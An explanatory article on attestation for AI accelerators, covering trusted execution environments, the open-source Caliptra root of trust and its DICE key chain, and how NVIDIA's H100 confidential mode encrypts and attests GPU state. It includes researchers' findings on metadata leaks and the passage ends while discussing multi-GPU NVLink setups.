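# Caliptra and confidential computing attestation for AI accelerators and GPUs

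## What must an AI chip prove before it receives secret data?

Confidential computing uses hardware techniques to protect data while a processor works on it. It depends on attestation, in which a machine produces signed evidence of what it is and which software it started, and a remote party checks that evidence before trusting the machine with secret data. Chipmakers first built these techniques into CPUs and later extended them to AI accelerators, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs. NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode on its data-center GPUs since the H100. Caliptra, an open-source hardware block started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, has the narrower job of giving a data-center chip an identity and reporting which firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) it has booted.

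### What an ordinary server exposes

Suppose a company has trained a language model and rents GPUs from a cloud provider to run it, and a hospital sends the model patient records to summarize. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, calls the company the model owner, the hospital the data owner and the cloud provider the service provider. The company wants to hide its model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from the other two. The hospital wants to hide its records and the model's answers from the company and the provider. The provider wants to be able to tell both customers truthfully that it cannot see any of this.

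On an ordinary server, a running model's data sits unencrypted in memory and on the links between chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the exposed data as the model's weights, the prompts, the generated text, and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text at every step. The hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, can read this data, and so can the host's operating system. Another tenant with enough privilege or someone with physical access to the machine could also read it.

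Providers commonly encrypt their disks and network links, as Microsoft does throughout its Azure cloud, but this does not protect data during computation. A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, which requires the actual values of both, so the server has to decrypt the weights before the model can produce any output. From then on, the plaintext is in memory that the provider's software controls. Engineers call it data in use, as opposed to data in storage or in transit. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted numbers, would in principle solve the problem, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference (running a trained model) requires.

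### Trusted execution environments and their threat model

The practical answer is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter unnoticed. In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to provide some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data inside, change that data, or change the code. The code requirement matters because an altered inference server could return good summaries to the hospital while copying every record to a log.

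On AI servers, the TEE is usually a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host's software. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. According to AMD (2023), an SEV-SNP virtual machine divides its memory into shared pages, which host software can reach, and private pages, which the hardware encrypts with keys unique to that machine. A table records the owner of every page, and the hardware checks it whenever software or a device requests access. The hypervisor still manages the virtual machine but cannot read its private pages. Software alone could not guarantee this, because whoever controls a lower layer of the system can circumvent protections in the layers above it.

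The distrusted parties include other applications on the host, the operating system and hypervisor, the administrators, the service provider as an organization, and the owner of the building and machines. The Confidential Computing Consortium also considers basic physical attacks in scope, such as extracting data from chilled memory modules, intercepting traffic on a bus, or plugging a malicious device into a port. Vendors' chips differ in how well they resist some of these attacks, including replay of old data.

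The consortium's design excludes three other kinds of attack: invasive work on the chip itself, with electron microscope probes for instance; tampering at the factory when the manufacturer makes the chip or installs its keys; and denial of service. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) likewise leaves sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service out of scope for NVIDIA's GPU. Denial of service is out of scope because a hostile hypervisor can always cut the virtual machine's network connection or the GPU's power. Doing so stops the hospital's work but doesn't reveal its records, because the hypervisor never holds the memory keys.

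A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as its timing or power use, from which an observer can infer the data. The consortium's example is a program that multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number. For each bit of the number, the program performs a doubling if the bit is 0 and a doubling plus an addition if it is 1. An attacker who cannot read the protected memory but can measure the processor's power draw sees which steps include the addition and recovers the whole number. Adding a dummy addition for every 0 closes this leak, so the people who write code for a TEE share responsibility for its secrecy with the people who build it. In *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), the Trusted Computing Group, a standards body, still describes side channels as a real risk on current machines. It adds that some customers may need to trust, and therefore inspect, the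 host software that guards against them.

A TEE therefore reduces the number of parties the company must trust, but the Confidential Computing Consortium says at least two remain: the manufacturer of the TEE hardware and whoever is responsible for the code running inside. The consortium aims only to make it no longer "economically or logically viable" for the operator to access the data, and concedes that a nation state may judge viability differently.

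### The attestation sequence

None of these protections helps if the company sends its weights to an ordinary server whose operator merely claims that they are on. Attestation replaces the claim with evidence. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard names for the participants. The attester is the machine being checked. The verifier is the party or service that checks the evidence, and the relying party is whoever acts on the result, here the company sending its weights. One organization can be both verifier and relying party. The manufacturer usually vouches for the chip's keys and publishes the measurements that approved firmware should produce.

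A typical exchange runs as follows.

1. As the chip starts, it computes a cryptographic hash of its firmware and of settings that affect security. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes, and the recorded hash is called a measurement.
2. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together, using a private key that outsiders cannot extract.
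4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the chip's public key up to the manufacturer, and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them.
5. The verifier checks the signature with that public key and makes sure that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values, the measurements that it expects from approved firmware and configuration.

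If everything matches, the company can send the model to the machine or release the key to an encrypted copy already there. Some cloud services automate this step.

Each part prevents a specific attack. Without measurements, the signature shows only that a genuine chip is present, and a genuine chip can run tampered firmware. If the chip did not sign its report, the host could forge one. Without the manufacturer's certificates, which tie the signing key to real hardware, anyone could generate a key pair and sign a flawless set of false measurements. Revocation lets the verifier reject a real key that has leaked. Without the nonce, an operator could record a good report, compromise the machine and then keep replaying the old report. Without reference values, a verifier could confirm that the hashes were authentic but not whether they matched approved firmware. These values also need protection,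 since an attacker who can edit them can have any firmware approved.

Two further conditions lie outside the cryptography. The evidence must come from the device that will receive the data, or an operator could use a well-configured machine to pass verification and then send the weights to a different one. The verifier's verdict must also have consequences. As the Trusted Computing Group points out, logging the results does not improve security if nobody looks at them.

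The nonce proves only that the chip signed the report after the verifier asked. The chip may have taken the measurements at startup, weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues add that the machine's state can change immediately after it signs. Attestation therefore narrows the period in which an unnoticed change could have happened, and each relying party has to decide how old an answer it will accept.

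### The root of trust

In the first step, an untrustworthy component taking the measurements could report any hash. Chips address this by starting in layers, with each layer measuring the next. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device with startup code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The startup code measures the bootloader before letting it run, and the bootloader then measures the kernel. The bootloader must not be able to alter the startup code's measurement of it.

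However, nothing runs before the read-only code, so nothing can measure it. This is the root of trust. Every later check depends on it, so a verifier must take the manufacturer's word that it behaves correctly. Designers keep it small and put it in hardware or unchangeable memory so that an attacker who controls the rest of the machine cannot rewrite it. The verifier must also trust the factory, because anyone who copies the signing keys during manufacture can forge evidence that passes every check listed above. Caliptra is this kind of root of trust, with a published design that outsiders can examine.

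### Why the CPU's protection stops short of the GPU

A GPU is a separate device connected to the CPU by a PCIe link, and a confidential VM treats every such device as untrusted by default. According to AMD, an ordinary device under SEV-SNP can reach only the VM's shared pages, so data must pass through a staging area there, called a bounce buffer, which the host's software can read. This is tolerable for a disk or a network card, because the VM can encrypt the data first and the device can store or forward it without decrypting it. A GPU has to compute on the unencrypted data, so it must hold keys, decrypt the data itself and keep the host out of its own memory. The company needs evidence that the GPU does all three.

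Protecting only the GPU usually fails as well. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), on private chat with a cloud-hosted model, points out that the inference server is a CPU program that handles the readable prompts and weights before the GPU receives its work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the CPU passes along encrypted data that only the accelerator can open, so a single TEE suffices. The more familiar arrangement has a TEE on each chip and an encrypted channel between them. The verifier must then check two sets of evidence, since a good report from the CPU does not cover the GPU's firmware.

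Two standards give the chips a common way to set this up. One is SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, which is used to authenticate a device, read its measurements and open an encrypted session with it. The industry body DMTF maintains it, and the latest edition consulted here is the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). According to the Trusted Computing Group, with new accelerators that support SPDM, the encrypted session can end inside the confidential VM, so the host's operating system carries traffic it cannot read.

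TDISP, a standard from the PCI industry group, lets a confidential VM check a device and then give it access to the VM's private memory. The device's configuration stays locked during the check, so the host cannot change it midway. Once the device passes, it no longer needs the bounce buffer. Both the CPU and the device have to support TDISP, and a given product may not, even though the standard is published. AMD warns in its white paper that finished products may differ from the design described there.

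### Known firmware and sound firmware

When a measurement matches its reference value, the company knows that the chip started the exact firmware the manufacturer approved, but not whether that firmware has flaws. If the manufacturer approved a version with a serious bug, its list includes that version's hash, and every chip that starts it passes attestation.

The value of a matching hash depends on who has examined the code behind it. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. It gives the example of a government that compels a cloud provider to install a compromised build. The customer would see a hash that matches the provider's records and would not know that the build was compromised. The group suggests independent audits that many customers can share, or publishing the deployed software with a tamper-evident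 log. The log cannot guarantee that anyone reads the code, but it does stop an operator from installing a malicious version and later denying it. Such scrutiny is currently difficult for GPUs. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct how NVIDIA's confidential mode works because the system is proprietary and highly complex.

Attestation is more useful once somebody has found a flaw. The manufacturer issues corrected firmware, the verifier drops the old measurement from its reference values, and machines that have not updated stop receiving secrets. This works if the flaw is outside the code that produces the evidence. Otherwise, a compromised chip can falsely report that it has installed the update. The Confidential Computing Consortium's remedy is to have the unchangeable part of the chip secure the update, so that the old firmware cannot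 forge the new firmware's evidence.

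## How does Caliptra identify a chip and its firmware, and which AI chips use it?

Caliptra's four founding companies introduced it in October 2022 through the Open Compute Project (OCP), where data-center operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. Many chips already had a root of trust, but manufacturers built them differently and kept some designs proprietary. OCP said in its launch statement that the resulting security properties were inconsistent, and that confidential computing now required each chip to prove it was trustworthy. Slides from Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, call the variety of designs a "massive drain" on operations. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, a newsletter report from the time of the launch, traces the project to Microsoft and Google, which wanted different roots of trust in their own and their suppliers' chips. AMD then sought a common design.

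OCP publishes the major revisions of the specification. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open hardware, hosts the source code and working documents. Caliptra joined the alliance in December 2022 (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Anyone may contribute to Caliptra or build it into a chip. According to the CHIPS Alliance slide deck *Caliptra*, a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and controls the trademark.

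### From a fused secret to a signed measurement

Caliptra is a small processor that manufacturers build into a larger chip, with its own read-only memory, cryptographic circuits and key storage. Its specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, is at revision 2.1 and still has unfinished passages. Caliptra bases the chip's identity on DICE, a Trusted Computing Group standard that derives a device's keys from a hardware secret and measurements of the firmware the device starts.

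The hardware secret begins as a random number that the factory scrambles and burns into one-time fuses. Each time the chip powers on, Caliptra's circuits unscramble the number, derive the first key from it and erase the unscrambled copy, which no software ever reads. The first key starts a chain in which each key signs the next key's certificate.

| Key | What enters it | Who signs its certificate |
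|---|---|---|
| IDevID, the permanent identity | The fused device secret | The manufacturer, at the factory |
| LDevID, the owner's identity | The above, plus random numbers from the hardware's owner | IDevID |
| AliasFMC | The above, plus the hash of Caliptra's first replaceable firmware (FMC), the debug state and the owner's firmware-signing key | LDevID |
| AliasRT | The above, plus the hash of Caliptra's main, or runtime, firmware | AliasFMC |
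| DPE keys | The above, plus measurements of the rest of the chip | AliasRT |

Behind each key is a secret value, the compound device identifier (CDI). For the two firmware layers, the derivation has this form:

CDI(FMC) = F( CDI(LDevID), hash of FMC, debug state, hash of owner's key )

CDI(RT) = F( CDI(FMC), hash of runtime firmware )

F is a one-way function, so nobody can recover its secret input from its output. Any change to the FMC changes every key below it. The certificates also list the hashes, so a verifier can see what changed. The FMC passes CDI(RT) to the runtime firmware but withholds CDI(FMC), so compromised runtime firmware cannot calculate the keys that an uncompromised version would have received.

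Each AliasFMC certificate carries a flag for the debug state, which matters because an engineer with an unlocked debug port may be able to read a customer's data straight from the chip's registers. If someone unlocks debugging on Caliptra itself, the hardware also clears its stored keys and replaces the device secret with a publicly known test value, so the chip can no longer sign under its real identity.

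The specification requires two signatures on each certificate. One uses ECDSA with the P-384 curve, which a large quantum computer could break, and the other uses ML-DSA-87, a newer standard designed to resist quantum attacks. Long-lived identities need this protection, such as the IDevID certificate, which is valid until the year 9999 and which the manufacturer cannot renew. The specification is not yet consistent, as its detailed certificate tables still list only ECDSA.

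### Random numbers from the owner

Caliptra gives the owner two 16-byte fuse slots because a device secret stolen at the factory or in transit would otherwise stay useful to the thief for the rest of the chip's life. The chip should mix a value that the owner supplies with output from its own random number generator, then burn the result into a free slot. After the next reset, the chip has a new LDevID that a thief who took the secret earlier cannot derive.

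The owner then registers the new LDevID and checks later certificates against it. The owner has to register it in a controlled setting, because the thief can also use the stolen IDevID key to sign a forged LDevID. The method does not protect against someone reading the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example while the chip is away for repair. The slots are optional, and a second-hand buyer may find both already used.

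"Owner" here means whoever runs the hardware, usually the cloud provider. A company that rents the accelerator and distrusts the provider gains little from the provider's list of identities, but it can still follow the certificate chain up to the manufacturer.

### Passive mode and subsystem mode

The first four keys identify the chip and Caliptra's own firmware. The accelerator's other firmware enters the evidence in one of two ways.

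In passive mode, which version 1.0 introduced, the accelerator's own startup code controls the boot. That code and each later layer of firmware check the next layer's signature and send its hash to Caliptra before running it. Caliptra authenticates only its own firmware and records the other measurements as received. It can hold only eight measurements until its runtime firmware has started. If the accelerator loads more than eight pieces of security-sensitive code or settings before then, the manufacturer must disable attestation until the accelerator is powered off and on again, because the evidence would be incomplete.

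Subsystem mode, new in version 2.0, lets Caliptra control which firmware starts. It adds a second processor, the manufacturer control unit (MCU), for firmware specific to the chip. A management controller elsewhere on the server sends the chip Caliptra's firmware, then a signed manifest of approved images, then the MCU's firmware. Caliptra hashes the MCU's firmware and lets the MCU run it only if the hash matches the manifest. The MCU then fetches the remaining firmware and submits each image to Caliptra for the same check. But outside the subsystem, the manufacturer has to build the circuits that keep an unapproved image from running.

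The full Caliptra subsystem is small by the standards of an AI chip. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) reports 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them in cryptographic hardware. The circuit for post-quantum algorithms accounts for nearly a third of the total.

### Signing for the accelerator, and catching old firmware

The accelerator's SPDM responder, which is software separate from Caliptra, exchanges messages with the verifier and passes Caliptra whatever needs a signature. The responder runs on one of the accelerator's processors in passive mode and on the MCU in subsystem mode. Caliptra signs through its DICE Protection Environment (DPE), an interface that derives keys for other parts of the chip and uses them on request. The responder never holds the private key, so an attacker who takes over the responder can request signatures but cannot copy the key to another machine.

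Suppose an accelerator uses Caliptra in passive mode. Version 7 of its firmware has a flaw that exposes memory, and the manufacturer has fixed it in version 8, but someone with access to the server reinstalls version 7.

1. The accelerator's startup code checks version 7's signature. The signature is valid, because the manufacturer signed this version before anyone knew of the flaw.
2. The startup code hashes version 7, deposits the hash in Caliptra and starts the firmware.
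3. The verifier sends a nonce. The responder passes it to the DPE, which signs it with a key derived from the current measurements, including version 7's hash.
4. The verifier follows the certificates down from the manufacturer. The hashes of Caliptra's FMC and runtime firmware match their reference values, so the verifier can rely on what Caliptra reports about the other firmware.
5. The last certificate lists version 7's hash. The verifier's reference values now include only version 8, so it rejects the accelerator, and the company keeps its model weights.

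An operator cannot get around this by presenting a certificate saved while version 8 was running, because the DPE allows a key to be used only while the measurements in its certificate match the chip's current state.

Caliptra can also block old versions of its own firmware. Each image carries a security version number, and Caliptra will not run an image whose number is below a counter stored in the fuses, even if its signature is valid. The counter can never be lowered, but large operators sometimes need to return to an earlier release. Under the specification, operators are therefore expected to raise the counter sparingly, and manufacturers can turn the feature off. Attestation against up-to-date reference values can detect old firmware that the counter doesn't block.

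Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware without restarting the chip, so a device might move from version A to a flawed version B and then to version C. A report on version C alone would not show the earlier versions. Caliptra therefore also keeps a cumulative register. Each update hashes the new measurement together with the register's previous value and stores the result in the register. A verifier replays the log of updates and checks that it gets the same result. Version B could alter other measurements in Caliptra's memory, but it could not erase its own entry from the register.

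### What Caliptra leaves to the rest of the chip

Microsoft's launch announcement, *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, says Caliptra "produces cryptographic proofs about the hardware protections in place for confidential workloads". Other circuits have to encrypt the accelerator's memory and keep customers' work separate, so a chip could contain a working Caliptra block but have no confidential mode. The specification limits Caliptra to tasks such as starting a system or setting up a job, and does not require it to encrypt data at the speed of the chip's links.

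The evidence also depends on the accelerator reporting correct measurements. In the example, version 7 cannot falsify its own hash, because the startup code had already deposited it. But version 7 could deposit a false hash for the next program it loads, and Caliptra would sign that hash too. The specification's threat table lists false measurements from the chip and tampering with measurements on their way to Caliptra, but leaves the countermeasures column blank. Subsystem mode reduces the problem because Caliptra calculates the hashes itself.

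Caliptra's threat model covers attackers who have physical access to the chip and disturb its voltage or clock, aim electromagnetic pulses at it, or measure its power use. It excludes attackers who open the chip's package, although the specification requires fuses that an attacker cannot read without destroying the chip. The threat model also excludes security at the factory.

The security firm NCC Group (2023) audited Caliptra's published design in August and September 2023. Microsoft commissioned the audit under an OCP review program. An audit of the design cannot show that a particular manufacturer built it into its chip correctly. Under the specification, manufacturers are meant to use the code unmodified, but the license lets them change it.

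### Versions and the proposals of 2026

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 on the project's roadmap; press report of the final specification in April 2024 | Identity, measurement and attestation |
| 1.1 | September 2024 on the roadmap | Bug fixes and faster signature operations |
| 2.0 | April 2025 on the roadmap | ML-DSA-87 signatures and subsystem mode |
| 2.1 | September 2025 on the roadmap; hardware design announced in October 2025 | ML-KEM, a post-quantum method of key exchange, and key management for encrypted drives |
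| 2.2 | Features described in August 2026, without a release date | Firmware loading over USB 2.0 |

The roadmap dates come from the project's slide deck. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the 2.1 hardware design. In its preview of October's OCP Global Summit, CHIPS Alliance (2026) outlined version 2.2 and several proposals that address the limits above.

One of them, from engineers at Google and AMD, would let a data-center operator or tenant discover a device's keys over SPDM and install its own certificates. Under the current specification, an owner who wants to sign an LDevID with its own certificate authority needs a proprietary procedure. In the proposal, the device generates a key pair and sends a certificate request that cryptographically ties the new key to its attested identity and measurements, so the operator or tenant can check the chip's state before signing. Early adopters can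 use manufacturer-specific SPDM messages for this, and OCP hopes to see the feature in SPDM 1.5. According to the preview, Caliptra is expected to adopt the feature, but the preview does not report that it has. Microsoft engineers separately proposed a way to refresh a chip's certificates without using up many fuses.

Engineers from Marvell and Altera want to make Caliptra the single source of the encryption keys that other blocks in a chip use, including those that protect memory, PCIe links and network traffic. A hardware transmitter would encrypt each key before sending it over the chip's internal wiring, and a receiver at the destination would decrypt it. The key used for this encryption would combine a random secret from startup with a secret built into the circuit design, and would be specific to the receiving block. The memory controller would still encrypt the data, but firmware would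 not have to handle its key. The engineers planned to discuss the release of version 1.0 of their specification at a summit.

### Confirmed chips and announced plans

The products most clearly confirmed to contain Caliptra are chips that manage or secure servers. The hardware news site ServeTheHome reports that ASPEED's AST2700, a controller for managing servers remotely, includes it. Axiado has integrated Caliptra into its server-security chip and demonstrated it with SPDM and with server platforms based on AMD's EPYC processors, though this does not show that the EPYC processors themselves contain Caliptra. Lattice (2026) says the AST1840, a management chip that combines Lattice and ASPEED technology, has a boot function based on Caliptra 2.x.

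No comparable public confirmation appears to exist for an AI accelerator, though AMD comes closest. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (October 2024) listed AMD, ASPEED and Axiado as companies that had integrated Caliptra 1.x into their products, but did not name the AMD product. AMD's launch text for its MI400 series of AI GPUs (2026) mentions secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs, but not Caliptra. ServeTheHome's report on AMD's more technical presentation at Hot Chips 2026 lists a "DICE-based root of trust" among the security features of a system built around the MI455X. Caliptra fits that description, but so would any other design that follows the DICE standard. AMD also cautioned that a malicious hypervisor can undermine some integrity guarantees on the current MI455X, though not the confidentiality of data and models.

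NVIDIA helped found the project and sits on its technical committee, but CHIPS Alliance did not include it among the 2024 integrators. NVIDIA's GPUs have their own boot process and certificate chain, and there appears to be no public confirmation that any of them contains Caliptra.

Google has announced the most specific plans. In *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon*, Shah (2024) quotes Google engineer Andrés Lagar-Cavilla on the 1.0 release and reports that Google was integrating Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers of CPUs, GPUs and other components. Shah expected the first chips from across the industry in 2026, while SemiAnalysis had reported a date of 2024 for Google's and Microsoft's own chips. Neither account mentions a TPU, and Google does not appear to have confirmed that any TPU includes Caliptra.

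Microsoft's Azure blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) refers to "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but names no chips. Kelly's slides describe the Azure Integrated HSM, a security chip that stores cryptographic keys and that Microsoft put in all new Azure servers in 2025, but they list it separately from Caliptra.

Shah lists Marvell among Caliptra's developers, and Marvell's work on key distribution shows that it is still active, but neither source identifies a Marvell product that contains Caliptra. Shah also reports that Antmicro, which supplies designs to chipmakers, was still developing a Caliptra-based security core for RISC-V, an open processor architecture, in 2024.

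Large customers may do more for adoption than these announcements. After talking to engineers at the 2022 launch, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy for their data centers. If they do, accelerators could contain Caliptra without their makers announcing it. Under the specification, Caliptra writes its own name into the LDevID certificate it generates, so an accelerator's certificates would offer a clue.

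## How does an NVIDIA GPU protect data and prove its state?

The H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation of data-center GPUs, was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. NVIDIA opened the mode to early users in July 2023 and made it generally available for single GPUs with CUDA 12.4, a release of its GPU programming platform. The mode builds on older protections, which Nertney traces through four generations. The V100 authenticated its firmware, and the T4 encrypted its own. The Ampere generation added an external controller that checked whether NVIDIA had revoked the firmware. Hopper put a root of trust on the GPU die.

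The mode also requires a CPU with SEV-SNP or TDX, because the GPU's driver runs in a confidential VM.

### One job on an H100

Suppose the company that wants to run its language model on a rented server now has a single H100 assigned to its confidential VM. The provider's host software turns on the GPU's confidential mode and resets the GPU. During the restart, the GPU's firmware erases its memory and sets up a hardware firewall before enabling the PCIe link. The company does not trust the host, which controls the mode, so it uses attestation to check whether the mode is really on.

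Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced together the rest of the startup sequence from driver code, patents and posts on NVIDIA's forum. The GPU contains several small processors that start in turn. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, after its read-only code authenticates its firmware. The driver in the VM then places the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, in ordinary shared memory and passes its location to the FSP. The FSP copies the first part of this firmware, checks NVIDIA's signature and lets it run. That part then checks the rest. The host could alter the firmware in shared memory, but the signature check would then fail.

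The driver also opens an SPDM session with the GSP. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side combines its own secret with the other's public value, so both compute the same master secret without sending it. They derive all their other keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues count six keys for the GSP, six for a security processor called SEC2 and 32 for the H100's eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. Each copy engine has separate keys for each direction of transfer, and for the driver and user programs.

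The company can now send its weights. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the route. Software in the VM encrypts a block of data in private memory and puts the result in the bounce buffer, which the host can read. A copy engine fetches the block, checks it and decrypts it inside the GPU. The encryption method, AES-GCM, has this form:

ciphertext, tag = Encrypt( key, counter, data )

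The tag is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute. Both sides advance the counter after every message, and the receiver uses its own copy instead of one sent with the data. If the host changes the ciphertext or replays an old message, the tags do not match and decryption fails.

The same key and counter value must never encrypt two different blocks, so the software has to replace the key before the counter runs out. As of its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) did not yet support key replacement in Hopper's multi-GPU mode or on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. In Hopper's multi-GPU mode, running out of counter values crashes the application, and the user has to restart the VM to get new keys.

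The weights sit unencrypted in the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory, so the GPU can multiply them at its usual speed. The firewall keeps the host out of this region, and a processing core that has read from the region cannot write outside it. Only engines that encrypt their output can carry results back to the VM. NVIDIA doesn't encrypt the H100's memory because the memory chips share a package with the GPU, and NVIDIA considers them safe there from everyday physical attack tools.

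The mode also disables the hardware performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing, and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health. When the job ends, the host resets the GPU, and the firmware erases the memory again before the next customer uses the card.

### Five certificates and 64 records

A verifier has to check the GPU before the company releases its weights. Gu and colleagues traced this check by intercepting the calls that NVIDIA's verification tools make.

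The verifier first collects a chain of five certificates: NVIDIA's root certificate, then those for the GPU model, the provisioning authority, the individual device and the attestation key. The last two come from the GPU and the others from the driver. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching chain. It checks each signature and queries NVIDIA's online status service to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

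Next, the verifier requests the attestation report, which the GPU signs with its attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware. The verifier uses these versions to download two signed files of reference values from NVIDIA's manifest service. It checks the files' signatures and compares the records with the allowed values in the files. It rejects the GPU if it finds any mismatch.

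The company can run these checks in the VM or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. A local verifier works without an internet connection, but its revocation data may be out of date. Because it runs inside the VM, the company also has to check the CPU's evidence before trusting the result. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the remote service checking the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements together, after which the customer releases the key that decrypts the model. Either way, NVIDIA makes the chip, issues its certificates, decides which ones to revoke and publishes the reference values.

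After attestation succeeds, the software in the VM marks the GPU as ready. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs can run only after this succeeds, but according to the 2025 release notes, the driver refuses work only until a "GPU-Ready" bit is set, which users can do by hand without attesting anything. The bit is already set in the developer mode, which re-enables the performance counters. Attestation fails on a GPU in that mode, but a customer who skips attestation could send data to it without noticing. The company is therefore better protected if it withholds the model's decryption key until its verifier has approved the evidence.

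### NVIDIA's chain and Caliptra's

NVIDIA's attestation key comes from a calculation much like Caliptra's:

attestation key = F( secret fused into the GPU, firmware measurements )

As with Caliptra, changing the firmware produces a different key. NVIDIA's permanent device key signs the attestation key's certificate directly, whereas Caliptra has more layers in between, including one for the owner's random numbers. Gu and colleagues describe no equivalent owner contribution in NVIDIA's chain.

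Outsiders can also see far less of NVIDIA's design than of Caliptra's, whose hardware description and firmware are public. NVIDIA has published its kernel drivers and verification tools, but most of the code inside the GPU is available only in compiled form, if at all. It is even unclear which processor performs attestation. Speakers at NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2023 said the FSP does, but in the company's patents SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But the conflicting accounts show how little a customer can learn about the firmware, even when its hash matches the expected value.

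Using Caliptra in an NVIDIA GPU would solve only part of this problem. It would let outsiders inspect the code that signs the evidence, but the GSP's firmware, which manages the GPU during a job, could remain closed.

### What IBM and Ohio State found

Gu and colleagues could not read the firmware, so they studied its behavior from outside. They used a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to a confidential VM. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open drivers and replaced a cryptographic library that CUDA uses with a version that logged every call. They then compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

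Software controls a GPU through registers, small storage locations that the host normally reaches over PCIe. One experiment tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. With it off, 7.94% of the locations returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero.

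That left 1,042 locations, or 0.02%, that still returned values. NVIDIA says the host needs some registers to manage the GPU, but it has not documented what these do. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them. Their scan does not show that any of the 1,042 reveals secret data. Because it only read the registers, it also cannot show whether the host can change them.

The other experiments followed data between the VM and the GPU. The researchers found six paths, each with its own protections.

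| Data path | What it carries | What the host could still observe |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management requests and replies | Message headers, queue positions and a table of memory addresses |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Data that the driver reads or writes | Timing that separates 4,096-byte transfers from much smaller ones |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
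| Unified virtual memory | Operations that manage memory shared by the CPU and GPU | Queue pointers and progress signals in a setup channel |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed memory | The commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Model weights, user data and programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The clearest leak was in the commands sent to the GSP. NVIDIA encrypts their contents but not the surrounding metadata. A hostile host can find the address table by searching memory for a page whose first entry is the page's own address. The table gives the location of the message queues, whose headers show when the driver sends a command and can help identify its type. Gu and colleagues suggest that the host could also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they do not report carrying out this attack.

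The scrubbing path has a similar weakness. SEC2 verifies the signature on each command to erase memory, so the host cannot forge these commands. But SEC2 cannot encrypt its replies, and the host could tamper with the signal to the driver that the GPU has finished.

None of these leaks exposed a model weight or a hospital record. They reveal activity, such as when the driver sends commands and roughly how much data it moves, and in some cases they might allow interference. The study does not confirm that weights and records are safe, because these travel along the CUDA path, where the researchers saw the software obtain encryption keys for the copy engines but could not follow the data itself. Their observations are consistent with NVIDIA's description, but they call their account of this path "reasoned speculation".

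Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the metadata and disguising the timing differences. Their paper does not include a response from NVIDIA.

### Multiple GPUs, Blackwell and Rubin

Large models need more memory than one GPU has, so servers connect several through NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, the host assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one confidential VM. Traffic to the CPU is encrypted, but NVIDIA left traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. The verifier checks the switches as well as the GPUs, but someone who could tap the links or switches could still read the unencrypted traffic.

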